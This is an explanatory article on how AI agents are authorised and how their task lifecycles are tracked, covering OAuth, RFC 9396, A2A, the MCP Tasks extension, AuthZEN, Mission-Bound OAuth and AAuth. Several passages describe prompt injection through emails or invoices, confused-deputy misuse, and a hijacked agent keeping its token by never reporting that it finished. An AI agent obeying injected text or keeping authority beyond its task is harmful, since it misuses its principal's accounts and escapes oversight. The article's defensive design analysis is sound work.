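# How AI agents are authorised for a task: lifecycles, subtasks and end conditions

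## What does it mean to authorise an agent for a task?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out work by operating other software, for example to read a calendar, search a database, send a message or pay a bill. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Authorising the agent means deciding which actions it may take on which resources, and recording that decision in a form that a bank or a calendar service can check when a request comes in. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authorisation, which determines what an identity may do, from authentication, which confirms that identity.

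Suppose Alice tells her agent to transfer $100 to Bob. She has approved one payment, but her bank may offer agents only one relevant permission, such as "may make transfers". The bank's system can check whether the agent holds that permission, but not whether Alice asked for this particular payment. Because the permission doesn't specify a recipient or an amount, a request to send $1,000 to a stranger would pass the same check.

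The permission in this example is typical of OAuth 2.0, the usual framework on the internet for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Agent protocols have adopted it. The Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect agents to tools, bases its authorisation rules on OAuth. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says that both this protocol and Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise only coarse permissions.

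### An OAuth grant, step by step

Before OAuth, people who wanted one application to use their account on another service often gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this: the application gained access to everything the password protected, the owner could not limit how long that access lasted, and shutting out one application meant changing the password, which locked out the others too. OAuth gives the application a token instead of the password, and defines four roles. Alice is the *resource owner* and the agent is the *client*. An *authorisation server* records her approval and issues tokens, and a *resource server* holds the account and acts on requests. A bank may run both servers.

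In the most familiar version of the process, Alice's payment goes like this:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the bank's authorisation server with a request that names a *scope*, for instance `payments.transfer`. A scope is a short text label, and the authorisation server defines what it means.
2. Alice logs in at the bank, so the agent never sees her password. A consent screen shows what the agent wants, and she approves.
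3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the agent with a code that stands for her approval.
4. The agent identifies itself to the authorisation server and hands over the code. The server checks both and returns an *access token*, the credential that the agent will show to the bank's payment system. It may add a *refresh token*.
5. The agent asks the resource server to make the payment and attaches the access token. The resource server validates the token and, if it is good for transfers, sends the money.
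6. Once the access token expires, the resource server rejects it. The agent then presents the refresh token to the authorisation server, which issues a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one.

Alice takes part only in the first three steps. The agent can repeat the last two without her for as long as the refresh token works, and no step records that Bob has received his money. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's established mechanisms determine whether a client may act for a user on a resource when the server issues a token. They don't take into account what the agent has done since then.

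Rich Authorization Requests, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the body behind OAuth and many other internet standards) published in May 2023 as RFC 9396, lets a client ask for permission in structured entries rather than bare labels. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, motivate it with a near twin of Alice's problem: a scope cannot adequately express permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. In their format, her approval might look like this:

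```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
  "creditorName": "Bob"
}
```

The authorisation server uses these details to ask for Alice's consent, and the two servers enforce them together. An entry's meaning still depends on the service that defines its type, so the bank decides whether this one would let the agent pay Bob $100 twice.

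*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, January 2020) lets a client trade one token for another, for example a narrower one for use with a back-end service. The exchange can result in impersonation, where the receiving service cannot tell the agent from Alice, or delegation, where the new token can name Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. This difference matters for the bank's records. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply plain OAuth to agents end up either replaying the user's own token or handing out broad static keys, and either choice destroys the accountability that OAuth was meant to provide.

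### The task, the authority and the credential

The task, the authority and the credential are easy to confuse. The *task* is the work to be done, here paying Bob $100. The *authority* is the set of actions the agent may take, which in the plain OAuth version is making transfers from Alice's account. The *credential* is the token the agent presents to prove its authority. "The agent's access has expired" could refer to any of the three, and each can end while the others continue.

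A credential often expires before the task is finished. For example, a one-hour access token might expire while the agent is still comparing flights. Alice hasn't withdrawn her authorisation, so the agent uses its refresh token and continues.

The task can also end before the token expires, and security people worry more about this case. Bob has his money within a minute, but the access token remains valid for the rest of the hour, and the refresh token can produce more access tokens after that. The authority an agent still has after its task ends is called *residual authority*. Shorter token lifetimes reduce it but don't address the cause, which is that a token's expiry doesn't depend on whether the payment went through. *Mission-Bound OAuth* therefore ties the agent's authority to a durable record of the approved task, called a Mission, whose lifetime doesn't depend on that of any token.

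Alice may also change her mind before the payment is made, and the token may keep working after she withdraws her permission. Hardt allows tokens that contain their own authorisation data and a signature, and a resource server that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept such a token until it expires. With Token Exchange, a helper's token can also outlast the token it came from. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, and whether revoking the original also revokes the new one depends on the implementation.

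Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. In Alice's case, the $1,000 transfer to a stranger is such a request. They conclude that authority should be decided at each tool call, when the agent tries to read, send or change something, rather than at the start with one broad credential.

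### Limiting the work and limiting the resources

South and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting an agent. *Task scoping* specifies which actions or workflows it may perform, from drafting a financial report down to creating one database entry. *Resource scoping* specifies which information, tools and interfaces it may use or modify. For Alice, "repay Bob for dinner" limits the task, and "use my current account but not my savings" limits the resources. The two overlap in practice, because an agent that cannot open the payroll folder cannot carry out any task that depends on it.

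The easiest limit to set is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "pay Bob $100 and do nothing else". South and colleagues regard this as incomplete protection because people give wrong or unclear instructions, attackers can add their own, and a prompt is hard to audit afterwards. Terms such as "private emails" or "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and rules that use them may conflict. The instruction also passes only between Alice and her agent, so the bank never receives it. South and colleagues give the example of a traveller who pastes a credit card number into the prompt and tells the agent to stay within budget. The budget then holds only as long as the model follows that instruction. They would rather have the booking service keep the card and enforce the spending limit.

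Attackers usually get in through *prompt injection*, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes as hiding malicious instructions in outside content that the agent reads, such as a document. This creates a new form of an old security problem, the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for a purpose or person that authority was never meant to serve. Surapani and colleagues say this can happen through an email inbox, because the agent has permission to read it and anyone can write to it. If Alice's agent looks there for Bob's account number, a message with a hidden instruction could supply a different number, and the bank would still see the right agent, a valid token and a permitted scope.

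South and colleagues therefore recommend structured limits on resources as the foundation, with plain language on top. Most resources can be listed individually, and ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "this directory is read-only" without interpreting anything. Even if an attacker tricks the model, it can do only what the rules allow. This argument is strong for files and databases. It helps Alice much less, because her task needs the same account and transfer function that a thief would use. Protecting her requires limits on the content of the action, namely its amount and payee, which an RFC 9396 entry can specify.

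### Where agent tasks and OAuth grants fail to match

Writing such an entry assumes that someone knows the amount and the payee in advance. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven use cases and finds that agents often break this assumption and several others that OAuth relies on. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires unless renewed; version 03 is dated 25 August 2026 and expires on 26 February 2027. It is an individual submission, not an adopted standard, and it proposes no protocol. It uses scenarios rather than measurements or incidents, so it can show what OAuth cannot express but not how often this causes harm.

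In their leading scenario, an assistant discovers partway through a task that it needs more permissions. On Monday Alice asks it to plan a picnic for Saturday. It reads her calendar, checks the weather and searches for parks. By Tuesday afternoon it has found one and needs two more permissions, `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. The consent screen lists those scopes without mentioning Monday's request, so Alice cannot tell it from a phishing attempt. She can grant or deny the permissions, but she cannot ask which park it is or whether there is a fee.

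Rich Authorization Requests would make Tuesday's prompt more precise, but Chen and colleagues note that the client has to fill in the values when it makes the request, and on Monday the assistant knows neither the park nor the price. A broad grant on Monday would avoid the interruption, but any later action within the grant would go ahead without anyone approving it, including one that Alice cannot undo. Chen and colleagues suggest letting her approve bounds instead, such as at most $100 for supplies within ten miles, and having the authorisation server check each later request against them. Cancelling the picnic is also awkward, because OAuth's standard revocation call withdraws a single token. To end everything connected with the picnic, an application must keep its own list of the picnic's tokens.

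Another mismatch arises when agents delegate to other agents. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a travel agent passes flight booking to a specialist, which passes payment to a third agent, which calls the bank. The bank can confirm that the third agent's token is valid for that agent, but it has no standard way to verify that the request traces back to the traveller through legitimate steps. Jones and colleagues provide a token field that can represent a chain of delegation, and *Bounded Agents* treats such nesting as an existing feature, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they write at one point that no standard exists for nesting the names of successive actors in a token. Recording who delegated to whom does not, however, reduce the authority passed on at each step. Software also cannot easily check that the authority has been reduced, because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues state,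 no standardised mechanism exists for comparing two arbitrary permission entries to see which one allows more.

If a user allows 100 units for a whole business trip and the assistant gives flights to one agent and the hotel to another, each agent can stay within its own permission while the two together overspend. A perfect delegation chain would not prevent this, and no standard gives agents run by different organisations a shared running total.

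Authorisation is also harder when an agent deals with another organisation. Chen and colleagues describe a manufacturer's purchasing agent that places an order with a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. The supplier's system needs to establish who is accountable for the agent, which employee it acts for, what it may order and whether anyone has since revoked that authority. It must do this within its normal response time and without calling the manufacturer's servers, which may be slow or unreachable. Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft for carrying a request's context from one service to the next, work only inside a single trust domain. OAuth Identity Chaining, another draft, works across domains, but only if the two authorisation servers have already established trust and exchanged keys. The supplier in this example has no such arrangement with the manufacturer, so it must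 either reject the order or accept an authority it cannot inspect.

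## How do agent protocols track a task's progress?

When one agent hands work to another, it needs to know whether the other has started, got stuck or finished. Agent protocols track this with a *task object*, a record of one piece of work. The software doing the work keeps the record, and whoever asked for the work can read it. Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links them to tools, each define one.

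Both have changed since 2025. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has reached version 1.0. The developers of its Java toolkit treat this version as final in Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released*. The Agentic AI Foundation's list of differences from 2025 includes new names for most methods and states. An agent must treat a request without a version header as version 0.3.

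MCP version 2025-11-25 had an experimental task feature, which an optional extension has since replaced. The proposal for the extension, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension*, has Final status, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes the same lifecycle under version 2026-07-28. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* gives the detailed rules and defines five task statuses.

### The states of a task

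In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the *client* and the agent that does it is the *server*. The client sends a message, and the server either answers directly or creates a task for work that will take longer. The server generates the task's identifier, `taskId`, and the client cannot supply its own.

In MCP, a task can begin when an agent calls a tool. The client declares in its request that it can handle tasks, but the server alone decides whether to return a finished result or a `taskId` for checking on the task later. The server must store the task durably before it sends the `taskId`, so a client that saves the `taskId` can resume checking after a crash.

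The table sets the two lists side by side. In A2A's data format each name also carries the prefix `TASK_STATE_`.

| Stage of the work | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks extension | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server has acknowledged the task | `SUBMITTED` | No separate status; a task usually starts as `working` | Work begins, or the task ends |
| Work is under way | `WORKING` | `working` | A pause or a final state |
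| Server needs information | `INPUT_REQUIRED` | `input_required` | Work resumes after a reply, or the task ends |
| Server needs credentials | `AUTH_REQUIRED` | No separate status | Work resumes once they arrive, or the task ends |
| Work has finished | `COMPLETED` | `completed` | Nothing; final |
| An error ended the work | `FAILED` | `failed` | Nothing; final |
| Someone cancelled the work | `CANCELED` | `cancelled` | Nothing; final |
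| Server declines the work, at the start or later | `REJECTED` | No separate status | Nothing; final |
| State is unknown | `UNSPECIFIED` | No separate status | Not defined |

A2A's list of states shows which are pauses and which are final but doesn't give every permitted move between them, so the last column also draws on A2A's rules for messages and cancellation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide for C# developers has a diagram in which a task moves back and forth between `working` and `input_required`, and reaches a final status only from `working`. The extension's own text is looser and, for example, allows a server to mark a task as failed at any point after its time limit has passed, whatever the task was doing.

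The two protocols also define "completed" differently. In A2A it means that the task finished successfully, while in MCP it means that the tool returned a result, which may report an error. If a booking tool replies that the flight is full, the MCP task is `completed`, because `failed` covers only faults in the exchange of messages. A program therefore has to read the result to know whether the flight was booked.

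### A flight booking in A2A

Suppose Alice's assistant asks an AI travel agent to book a flight. The first few messages follow an example in the A2A Protocol specification, and the later steps apply its rules.

1. The assistant sends "Book me a flight". The travel agent creates a task with a new `taskId` and a `contextId`, which identifies the wider conversation. The task is `SUBMITTED`, then `WORKING`.
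2. The travel agent doesn't know the route. It moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a question. With the default settings, this is when the assistant gets its first response, because the server holds the response back until the task pauses or ends.
3. The assistant answers "From San Francisco to New York" in a message with the same `taskId`. The task returns to `WORKING`.
4. The airline wants an access token for Alice's account before it will take the booking. The travel agent moves the task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. Alice approves access on the airline's consent screen, the travel agent gets its token through OAuth, and the task resumes.
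5. The travel agent books the seat and attaches the confirmation as an *artifact*, A2A's term for the output of a task. The task is now `COMPLETED`.
6. Alice asks for a later flight. The assistant sends this request with the same `contextId` and lists the old `taskId` as a reference. The travel agent creates a second task for the change.

The change request does not reopen the first task, because a task in a final state accepts no more messages. If the assistant had sent its message to the old `taskId`, the travel agent would have returned an error. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* defends this rule because it gives clients a reliable, fixed record of which request produced which output. The rule also means that developers don't have to decide each time whether to restart an old task or create a new one.

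The assistant has to do some extra bookkeeping because the first task stays `COMPLETED`, with its original confirmation attached, even after Alice has given up that seat. A2A leaves it to the client to track which confirmation is the latest.

Sources differ on the fourth step. A2A 1.0 classes `AUTH_REQUIRED` as an interruption, like `INPUT_REQUIRED`, so a waiting client gets its response at that point. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for the task records of one of its agent services, classes the same state as neither interrupted nor final, because the credentials are meant to arrive outside the protocol. If a server followed Google Cloud's definition and its client followed A2A 1.0, the client might keep waiting for a response and not learn that the server needed credentials.

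### Related tasks and subtasks

The `contextId` links Alice's booking to her change request. A client can request all the tasks in one context from an A2A server, which returns those the client has permission to see. Messages can also refer to specific earlier tasks. In an example from *Life of a Task*, a traveller books a flight to Helsinki, then a hotel and a snowmobile trip that both depend on the flight, then a spa session that depends on the hotel. Once the flight task is complete, the hotel and snowmobile tasks can run in parallel.

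These links give the server background for interpreting a request, but they don't make one task the parent of another. The A2A task object has fields for its own identifier, context, status, outputs, message history and custom data, but none for a parent task. The cancel operation takes a single `taskId`, so cancelling the Helsinki flight doesn't affect the hotel task. To cancel the whole trip, the client has to list the tasks in the context and cancel each one.

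The grouping is weaker still when the travel agent brings in another agent, such as the hotel agent. The travel agent then becomes the client in a separate A2A exchange, and the hotel agent generates its own `taskId`. A2A lets a server accept a `contextId` from its client, but it advises clients not to send one unless they know how the server will treat it. As a result, Alice's assistant and the hotel agent will in many cases have no shared identifier connecting their records.

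MCP's extension does not group tasks. Each task belongs to one tool call, and the task object has no context or parent field. The 2025-11-25 version of MCP let clients list tasks, but the extension dropped this because a poorly restricted list could show one caller another caller's tasks. An agent that makes five tool calls for one trip must therefore keep its own list of the five task identifiers.

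An application that cancels a trip therefore has to trace its tasks much as it has to trace its OAuth tokens, and it can't derive either list from the other. These task records don't specify the authority that each helper receives.

### Cancelling a task and keeping its record

An A2A client cancels a task by sending `CancelTask`. The server must try to stop the work, but the A2A Protocol specification does not guarantee success, because the work may already be finished or past the point where the server can stop it. If the task is already in a final state, the server returns an error. Sending the request twice does no harm.

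MCP requires even less of the server, whose only duty after a `tasks/cancel` request is to acknowledge it. The server may keep working, and the task may later show `completed`. The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the request. If Alice's assistant does so while the airline is processing her booking, she may still get the seat, but the assistant will have no record to prompt it to check.

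Neither cancel operation includes a step for reversing what the agent has already done. Cancelling a task just after the airline has issued the ticket doesn't refund it. Refunding it takes a new action, which may require authority the agent didn't need for the booking.

The protocols also differ in how long they keep a task's record. Each MCP task has a `ttlMs` field, which gives its lifetime in milliseconds from creation, or `null` for no limit. When that time runs out, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. One of the extension's examples sets the value to 3,600,000, or one hour, and the server can change it while the task is running. A2A's task object has no such field, but A2A servers can delete finished tasks, and the error for an unknown `taskId` covers tasks "already completed and purged".

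`ttlMs` limits how long the server keeps the task's record, not how long the agent's permission lasts. Access tokens commonly last an hour and expire separately. A server can delete the record of a booking while the agent's token still works, or keep the record for years after the token has expired.

### A finished task can leave a working token

The states in the table describe what is happening to the work, not what the agent is authorised to do. When Alice's assistant sees `COMPLETED`, it knows that the travel agent has stopped working on the booking, but the travel agent may still be able to make another.

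A2A deliberately leaves credentials to existing web security systems. A client gets its credentials outside the protocol and attaches them to every request. The server must authenticate each request and then apply its own authorisation policy, which may depend on the skill requested, the action, rules about data, or OAuth scopes. These checks protect the task record. For example, a server must confirm that a client has the right to read or cancel a particular task. The definitions of the final states and the rules for `CancelTask` include no step that revokes a token. The specification recommends that agents have some way of revoking credentials, but only as general good practice, unconnected to the end of a task.

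The MCP extension has no rule about access tokens either, but it lets a server treat the `taskId` as a bearer token, so anyone who holds the identifier can reach the task's stored state. The server must therefore make the identifier too random to guess. Deleting the task makes the identifier useless but does not affect the OAuth token the agent used to call the tool.

In Alice's case, the travel agent obtained a token from the airline in the fourth step. When the task reaches `COMPLETED`, the travel agent updates its own record and informs Alice's assistant. The airline isn't part of the A2A exchange and receives no update, so even if the task record is accurate, the end of the task doesn't stop the airline's server from accepting the token.

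Permission can also end before the task does. If Alice withdraws the airline's permission while the travel agent is still comparing fares, the task continues to show `WORKING`. The travel agent finds out when the airline rejects a request. It might then ask for new credentials by returning the task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`, or give up and report `FAILED`.

An organisation could connect the two systems itself. A2A lets a client register a web address where the server sends status updates, and software at that address could revoke the task's tokens when a final state arrives. This would remove much of the residual authority in ordinary cases. But the server may stop trying to deliver an update after repeated failures. The updates also come from the agent whose authority is supposed to end, so a dishonest or hijacked agent could keep its token by never reporting that it had finished. Acknowledgement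 of an MCP cancellation would also be a poor trigger if access should end only after work has stopped, because the server may still be working. *Mission-Bound OAuth* instead gives the record of the approved task its own states, separate from these execution states.

### The task handle in AuthZEN

Software that controls access to a resource sometimes refuses a request that a manager could approve. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard way to request that approval, and calls the approval request a "task". AuthZEN is an OpenID working group. Its main interface lets the software that controls access, called the *policy enforcement point*, query a separate *policy decision point* about whether to allow an action. The profile is Draft 1, from June 2026, and not an adopted standard.

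In the draft's running example, Alice tries to read a document called `q4-plan` at 20:15 on 30 April 2026. The decision point refuses but indicates that she can request access until 20:25. The enforcement point submits a request with her reason, a customer renewal review, and receives a *task handle*, which consists of an identifier and a web address for checking on the request. Another authorised program can use the handle later, so an agent can shut down while a person decides.

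An AuthZEN task starts as `pending` and changes state once, to `approved`, `denied`, `expired`, `cancelled` or `failed`. A request for several permissions at once can also end as `partial` if the outcomes differ. A service may add other statuses, and an enforcement point that doesn't recognise one must treat the request as not approved. A service can choose whether to let the enforcement point cancel a request. If it does, a successful cancellation returns the task as `cancelled`, a firmer result than A2A or MCP offers.

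An `approved` status does not by itself give Alice access. In the example, her manager approves the request at 20:42, and the approval lasts until 00:42. The enforcement point must then send the decision point a new request with the approval attached. The decision point applies its current policy, checks whether anyone has revoked the approval, and can still refuse. Any access token that an authorisation server issues on the basis of the approval must expire no later than the approval does. AuthZEN therefore links the approval to a token's lifetime, while the A2A and MCP task states have no such link. The limit on the token's lifetime depends on when the approval expires, not on when the task handle does. In this example, the handle expires at 23:00, an hour and 42 minutes before the approval.

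One piece of work could involve all of these records at once. If Alice asked an agent to prepare the renewal review, its A2A task might be at `AUTH_REQUIRED` while the AuthZEN task was `pending`. If she cancelled the A2A task at 20:30 but nobody cancelled the access request, her manager could still approve the request at 20:42. Although nobody would be preparing the review any more, the decision point could accept that approval until 00:42.

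## How is an approved task recorded in an authorisation system?

An A2A or MCP task record tracks the progress of work, and an OAuth token carries a permission, but neither shows which work a person approved. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the authorisation server keep a lasting record of the approved task, called a *Mission*, and issue tokens only while that record is active. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft (version 00, dated 6 July 2026 and expiring on 7 January 2027), not an adopted standard. McGuinness had earlier published a broader architecture, *Mission-Bound OAuth*, to collect feedback before splitting it into separate drafts.

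In the draft's running example, Alice asks an agent to reconcile her company's invoices for the third quarter of 2026 and to post adjustments under $500. The agent does both in the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds its invoices and accounts.

### Why a scope, a token or a consent record is not enough

With plain OAuth, the agent might ask for two scopes, `invoices.read` and `journal-entries.write`, where a journal entry is a change to the accounts. McGuinness compares OAuth's existing objects with an approved task and finds that each lacks something:

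- A scope names a permission. It doesn't record what work the permission is for or when that work ends. A Rich Authorization Requests entry can add the $500 limit, but it leaves out the same information.
- An access token is short-lived, and its identifier refers only to the token. If the agent collects thirty tokens during the reconciliation, it has thirty identifiers and none for the reconciliation itself.
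- A refresh token lets the agent keep getting access tokens, but it doesn't fix what Alice approved.
- A consent record proves that Alice approved something on a certain day. It has no effect on what the agent does in the following weeks.

If Alice's company hands the reconciliation to an outside accountant in November, none of these objects connects the agent's remaining tokens to that decision.

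McGuinness's criticism of the refresh token is slightly too strong, since OAuth already prevents it from producing access tokens with a wider scope than Alice granted. The closest existing object is the grant in Grant Management for OAuth 2.0, an OpenID specification that keeps the permissions a user consented to in a durable record the user can revoke. McGuinness objects that this record contains neither the task nor proof of what the user approved, and doesn't control whether the server may issue another token. A developer could probably add these features to a grant, so the case for a separate object is strongest where an organisation needs all of them and wants different products to handle them in the same way.

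McGuinness intends Missions for tasks that involve several tokens, requests or services. He recommends ordinary OAuth for a single request, so Alice's $100 payment to Bob wouldn't need a Mission. He also advises against one broad Mission for everything an agent does. An agent with ten tasks should have ten Missions, each with its own approval.

### The Mission Intent and the Authority Set

The agent begins by submitting a *Mission Intent*, a structured description of the task. For the invoices, a shortened version looks like this:

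```json
{
  "resources": ["https://erp.example.com"],
  "goal": "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500.",
  "constraints": [
    "Read only invoices issued in 2026-Q3.",
    "Post journal entries under $500."
  ],
  "controls": { "max_derivations": 200 },
  "success_criteria": [
    "Each posted adjustment references a source invoice."
  ],
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
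```

The agent sends this directly to the authorisation server in a Pushed Authorization Request, an existing OAuth mechanism. The server returns a reference, and Alice's browser carries only that reference when she goes to approve the request. If someone adds a different Intent to the browser request, the server ignores it.

The server treats the Intent as untrusted. It must reject any top-level field that the draft doesn't define, because Alice would see that field on the approval screen and the server would include it in a hash of the Intent. This rule also stops an agent from supplying its own value for a field that only the server should produce.

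The server then works out which permissions the task needs. The result is the *Authority Set*, a list of Rich Authorization Requests entries. Alice's task produces two, shown here without their type and delegation rules:

```json
[
  {
    "actions": ["invoices.read"],
    "resource": "https://erp.example.com",
    "constraints": {
      "resource_issued_before": "2026-09-30T23:59:59Z",
      "resource_issued_after": "2026-07-01T00:00:00Z"
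    }
  },
  {
    "actions": ["journal-entries.write"],
    "resource": "https://erp.example.com",
    "constraints": {
      "max_amount": { "amount": "500.00", "currency": "USD" }
    }
  }
]
```

The entries don't match Alice's wording exactly. `max_amount` is a ceiling, so the agent may post an adjustment of exactly $500, although the goal says "under $500". The ceiling also applies to each action separately, so the agent could post a hundred adjustments of $499. The draft has no way to limit the running total, and McGuinness leaves that to an experimental companion document.

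Two authorisation servers may derive different Authority Sets from the same Intent, because each applies its own policy. McGuinness accepts this because the ERP system enforces the entries and never the Intent, so in his view only the format and meaning of the entries must be the same everywhere. Each server must record which version of its policy it used, so that an auditor can review the derivation.

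### Which fields grant authority?

Only the entries in the Authority Set grant authority. Some fields of the Intent shape or limit those entries, and the rest only provide information for people to read.

| Field in the Intent | Effect on the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| `goal` and `constraints` | Guide the server when it derives the entries, but grant nothing |
| `resources` | Sets an outer boundary, since every entry must concern a resource on this list |
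| `proposed_authority` (optional) | Contains the agent's own suggested entries, which the server may narrow but not exceed |
| `expires_at` | Sets the latest expiry time for any token that the server issues for the task |
| `controls` | Holds limits that software can check, such as 200 rounds of token issuance |
| `success_criteria` and `purpose` | None; Alice and later auditors can read them |

Alice could easily misread a success criterion as a limit. Her Intent says that each adjustment must refer to a source invoice, but neither entry in the Authority Set contains that condition. If the agent posts a $300 adjustment without a source invoice, the ERP system will accept it. McGuinness therefore requires the approval screen to show the Authority Set, not just the goal.

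The separation gives some protection against prompt injection, because text hidden in an invoice can't add an entry to an Authority Set that Alice has already approved. An attacker may still get the agent to misuse the authority it has, for example to post false adjustments of up to $500. The entries also can't control how information moves between permitted actions. McGuinness notes that they can't let an agent read secrets and write documents but forbid it to write the secrets into the documents.

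### Approval and the two hashes

Alice approves the Mission through OAuth's usual browser process, with several additional duties for the server:

1. The server authenticates her. The full version of the example requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from her phone.
2. It establishes whom the task is for. A manager may approve a task for an employee, in which case the record names the manager as *Approver* and the employee as *Subject*. Here Alice is both.
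3. It shows her the two entries, with the goal, the expiry date and other limits as context.
4. It computes one hash of the Intent and another of the Authority Set.
5. It creates the Mission record and issues the authorisation code in a single operation.

If the Authority Set changes after Alice has seen it but before she consents, the server must get her consent to the new version.

The agent wrote the goal, so it could try to make its own text look like an official permission. The server must therefore make the entries look different from anything the agent supplied. McGuinness also wants the screen to show which limits the organisation enforces. This matters for the $500 ceiling, because an older resource server that checks only scopes would let the agent write journal entries of any amount.

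The draft records a single accountable Approver. A company that requires two signatures can collect the second outside the protocol, but the Mission record has no standard place for it.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The server calculates both hashes in the same way:

```text
"sha-256:" + base64url(SHA-256(canonical_JSON({typ, iss, value})))
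```

`value` is the approved Intent for `intent_hash` and the Authority Set for `authority_hash`. `typ` identifies which of these the server hashed, and `iss` identifies the server, so nobody can present one server's commitment as another's. Canonical JSON is a fixed way of writing data, so two programs hashing the same data start from the same bytes. It preserves the order of lists, so swapping Alice's two entries would change `authority_hash` but not her permissions.

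The server puts `authority_hash` in every token, so other parties will hold copies of it. An auditor who has the full Authority Set can recompute the hash and check that the server hasn't altered the permissions since Alice approved them. The task description is less protected because the draft requires `intent_hash` in the record but not in the tokens. A dishonest server could rewrite Alice's goal, recompute the hash and store both, and an auditor would need an earlier copy of `intent_hash` to catch this.

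Neither hash proves that the permissions fit the goal. If the server had derived permission to post adjustments of up to $5,000, both hashes would still verify. Alice has to catch such an error on the approval screen. The hashes can't show how clearly the screen presented the permissions, although an optional companion draft adds a hash of what it displayed.

### The Mission record and its tokens

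Once Alice approves, the authorisation server stores a record like this one, again in shortened form:

```json
{
  "id": "msn_8RfX2Lqv...",
  "state": "active",
  "issuer": "https://as.example.com",
  "client_id": "s6BhdRkqt3",
  "subject": { "sub": "user_3p2q8mN1a0kV7tR" },
  "approver": { "sub": "user_3p2q8mN1a0kV7tR" },
  "intent": { "goal": "Reconcile Q3 invoices ..." },
  "authority_set": [ "...the two entries..." ],
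  "intent_hash": "sha-256:wQ7p4LHn...",
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:l3KvZ4mP...",
  "policy_version": "deploy-policy:v17",
  "created_at": "2026-10-15T14:32:11Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The `client_id` field identifies the agent. Only the `state` field can change after approval, so if Alice later wants to allow adjustments of up to $800, she has to approve a new Mission. The server must keep each Mission's record for a declared period after the Mission ends.

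A Mission's `id` is a random string that serves as a reference, not a credential. An agent gains nothing by copying another agent's Mission `id`, because the server finds the Mission from the authorisation code, refresh token or access token that the agent presents.

The agent exchanges its authorisation code for an access token, which lasts 300 seconds in the example. The token contains the two permission entries and a `mission` field with the record's `id`, `issuer` and `authority_hash`. When the agent calls the ERP system, the system checks the token and enforces the entries without contacting the authorisation server. If it can't enforce `max_amount`, it must refuse the request.

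Before issuing each new token, the authorisation server checks that the Mission is still active. It also counts the tokens it has issued and stops at the 200 that the Intent allows. Each token lasts five minutes, so 200 tokens used one after another give the agent at most 16 hours and 40 minutes of access between October and the end of December. McGuinness says that a server that adds Mission data to its tokens without making these checks does not implement the draft.

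If the ERP system logs the Mission's `id` with each request, as the draft recommends, the company can later find everything the agent did for the reconciliation, whichever token it used. The shared identifier also reduces Alice's privacy, because services that receive tokens for the same Mission can link their records of her activity. The tokens also reveal business details such as the $500 ceiling.

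The record does not control individual actions. While a token is valid, the agent can do anything the token allows, whatever its reasons. McGuinness considers this enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short tokens. For actions with serious consequences, he wants a separate system to check each action when the agent attempts it, and he leaves that system to another draft.

### AAuth leaves the task in plain language

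*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) starts from the view that a list of permissions cannot capture what a person wants. Dick Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, but AAuth is a separate protocol rather than an extension of OAuth. Version 11 of his Internet-Draft is dated 25 September 2026 and expires on 29 March 2027. The draft is also an individual submission, not an adopted standard.

AAuth adds a *Person Server*, which represents the person and which the person chooses. The agent can propose a mission to this server, although missions are optional. In Hardt's example, the task is a holiday in Japan:

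1. The agent sends a written description. It wants to plan and book a trip next month for two adults, with a budget of around $5,000, and to propose an itinerary before it books. It also lists the tools and websites it expects to use.
2. The person can question the agent through the Person Server, and either the person or the server can edit the description before approval.
3. The Person Server returns the approved text and its SHA-256 hash. It also returns a *person token* for each approved website, which identifies the person to that site but carries no authorisation.
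4. If the airline's site wants consent for a particular kind of access, it gives the agent a signed *resource token* that describes the access. The agent takes this to the Person Server and may explain why it needs it.
5. The Person Server compares the request with the mission and with a log of the agent's earlier requests. If the request fits, the agent receives an *auth token* for the site. Where the airline runs its own policy server, that server must also agree and issues the token.

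All three kinds of token carry the mission's hash in a field called `mission_s256`. Earlier versions of AAuth sent the mission in a separate request header, `AAuth-Mission`, which Hardt removed in version 11. The hash covers the description itself, so the tokens carry a commitment to the task text outside the server that stores it. McGuinness's tokens carry such a commitment only for the permissions.

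The Person Server evaluates requests for tokens, not every later call to the airline, so a single auth token may cover several calls that nobody compares with the mission. Two of AAuth's five access modes don't use a person token, and a mission doesn't govern access to resources in those modes.

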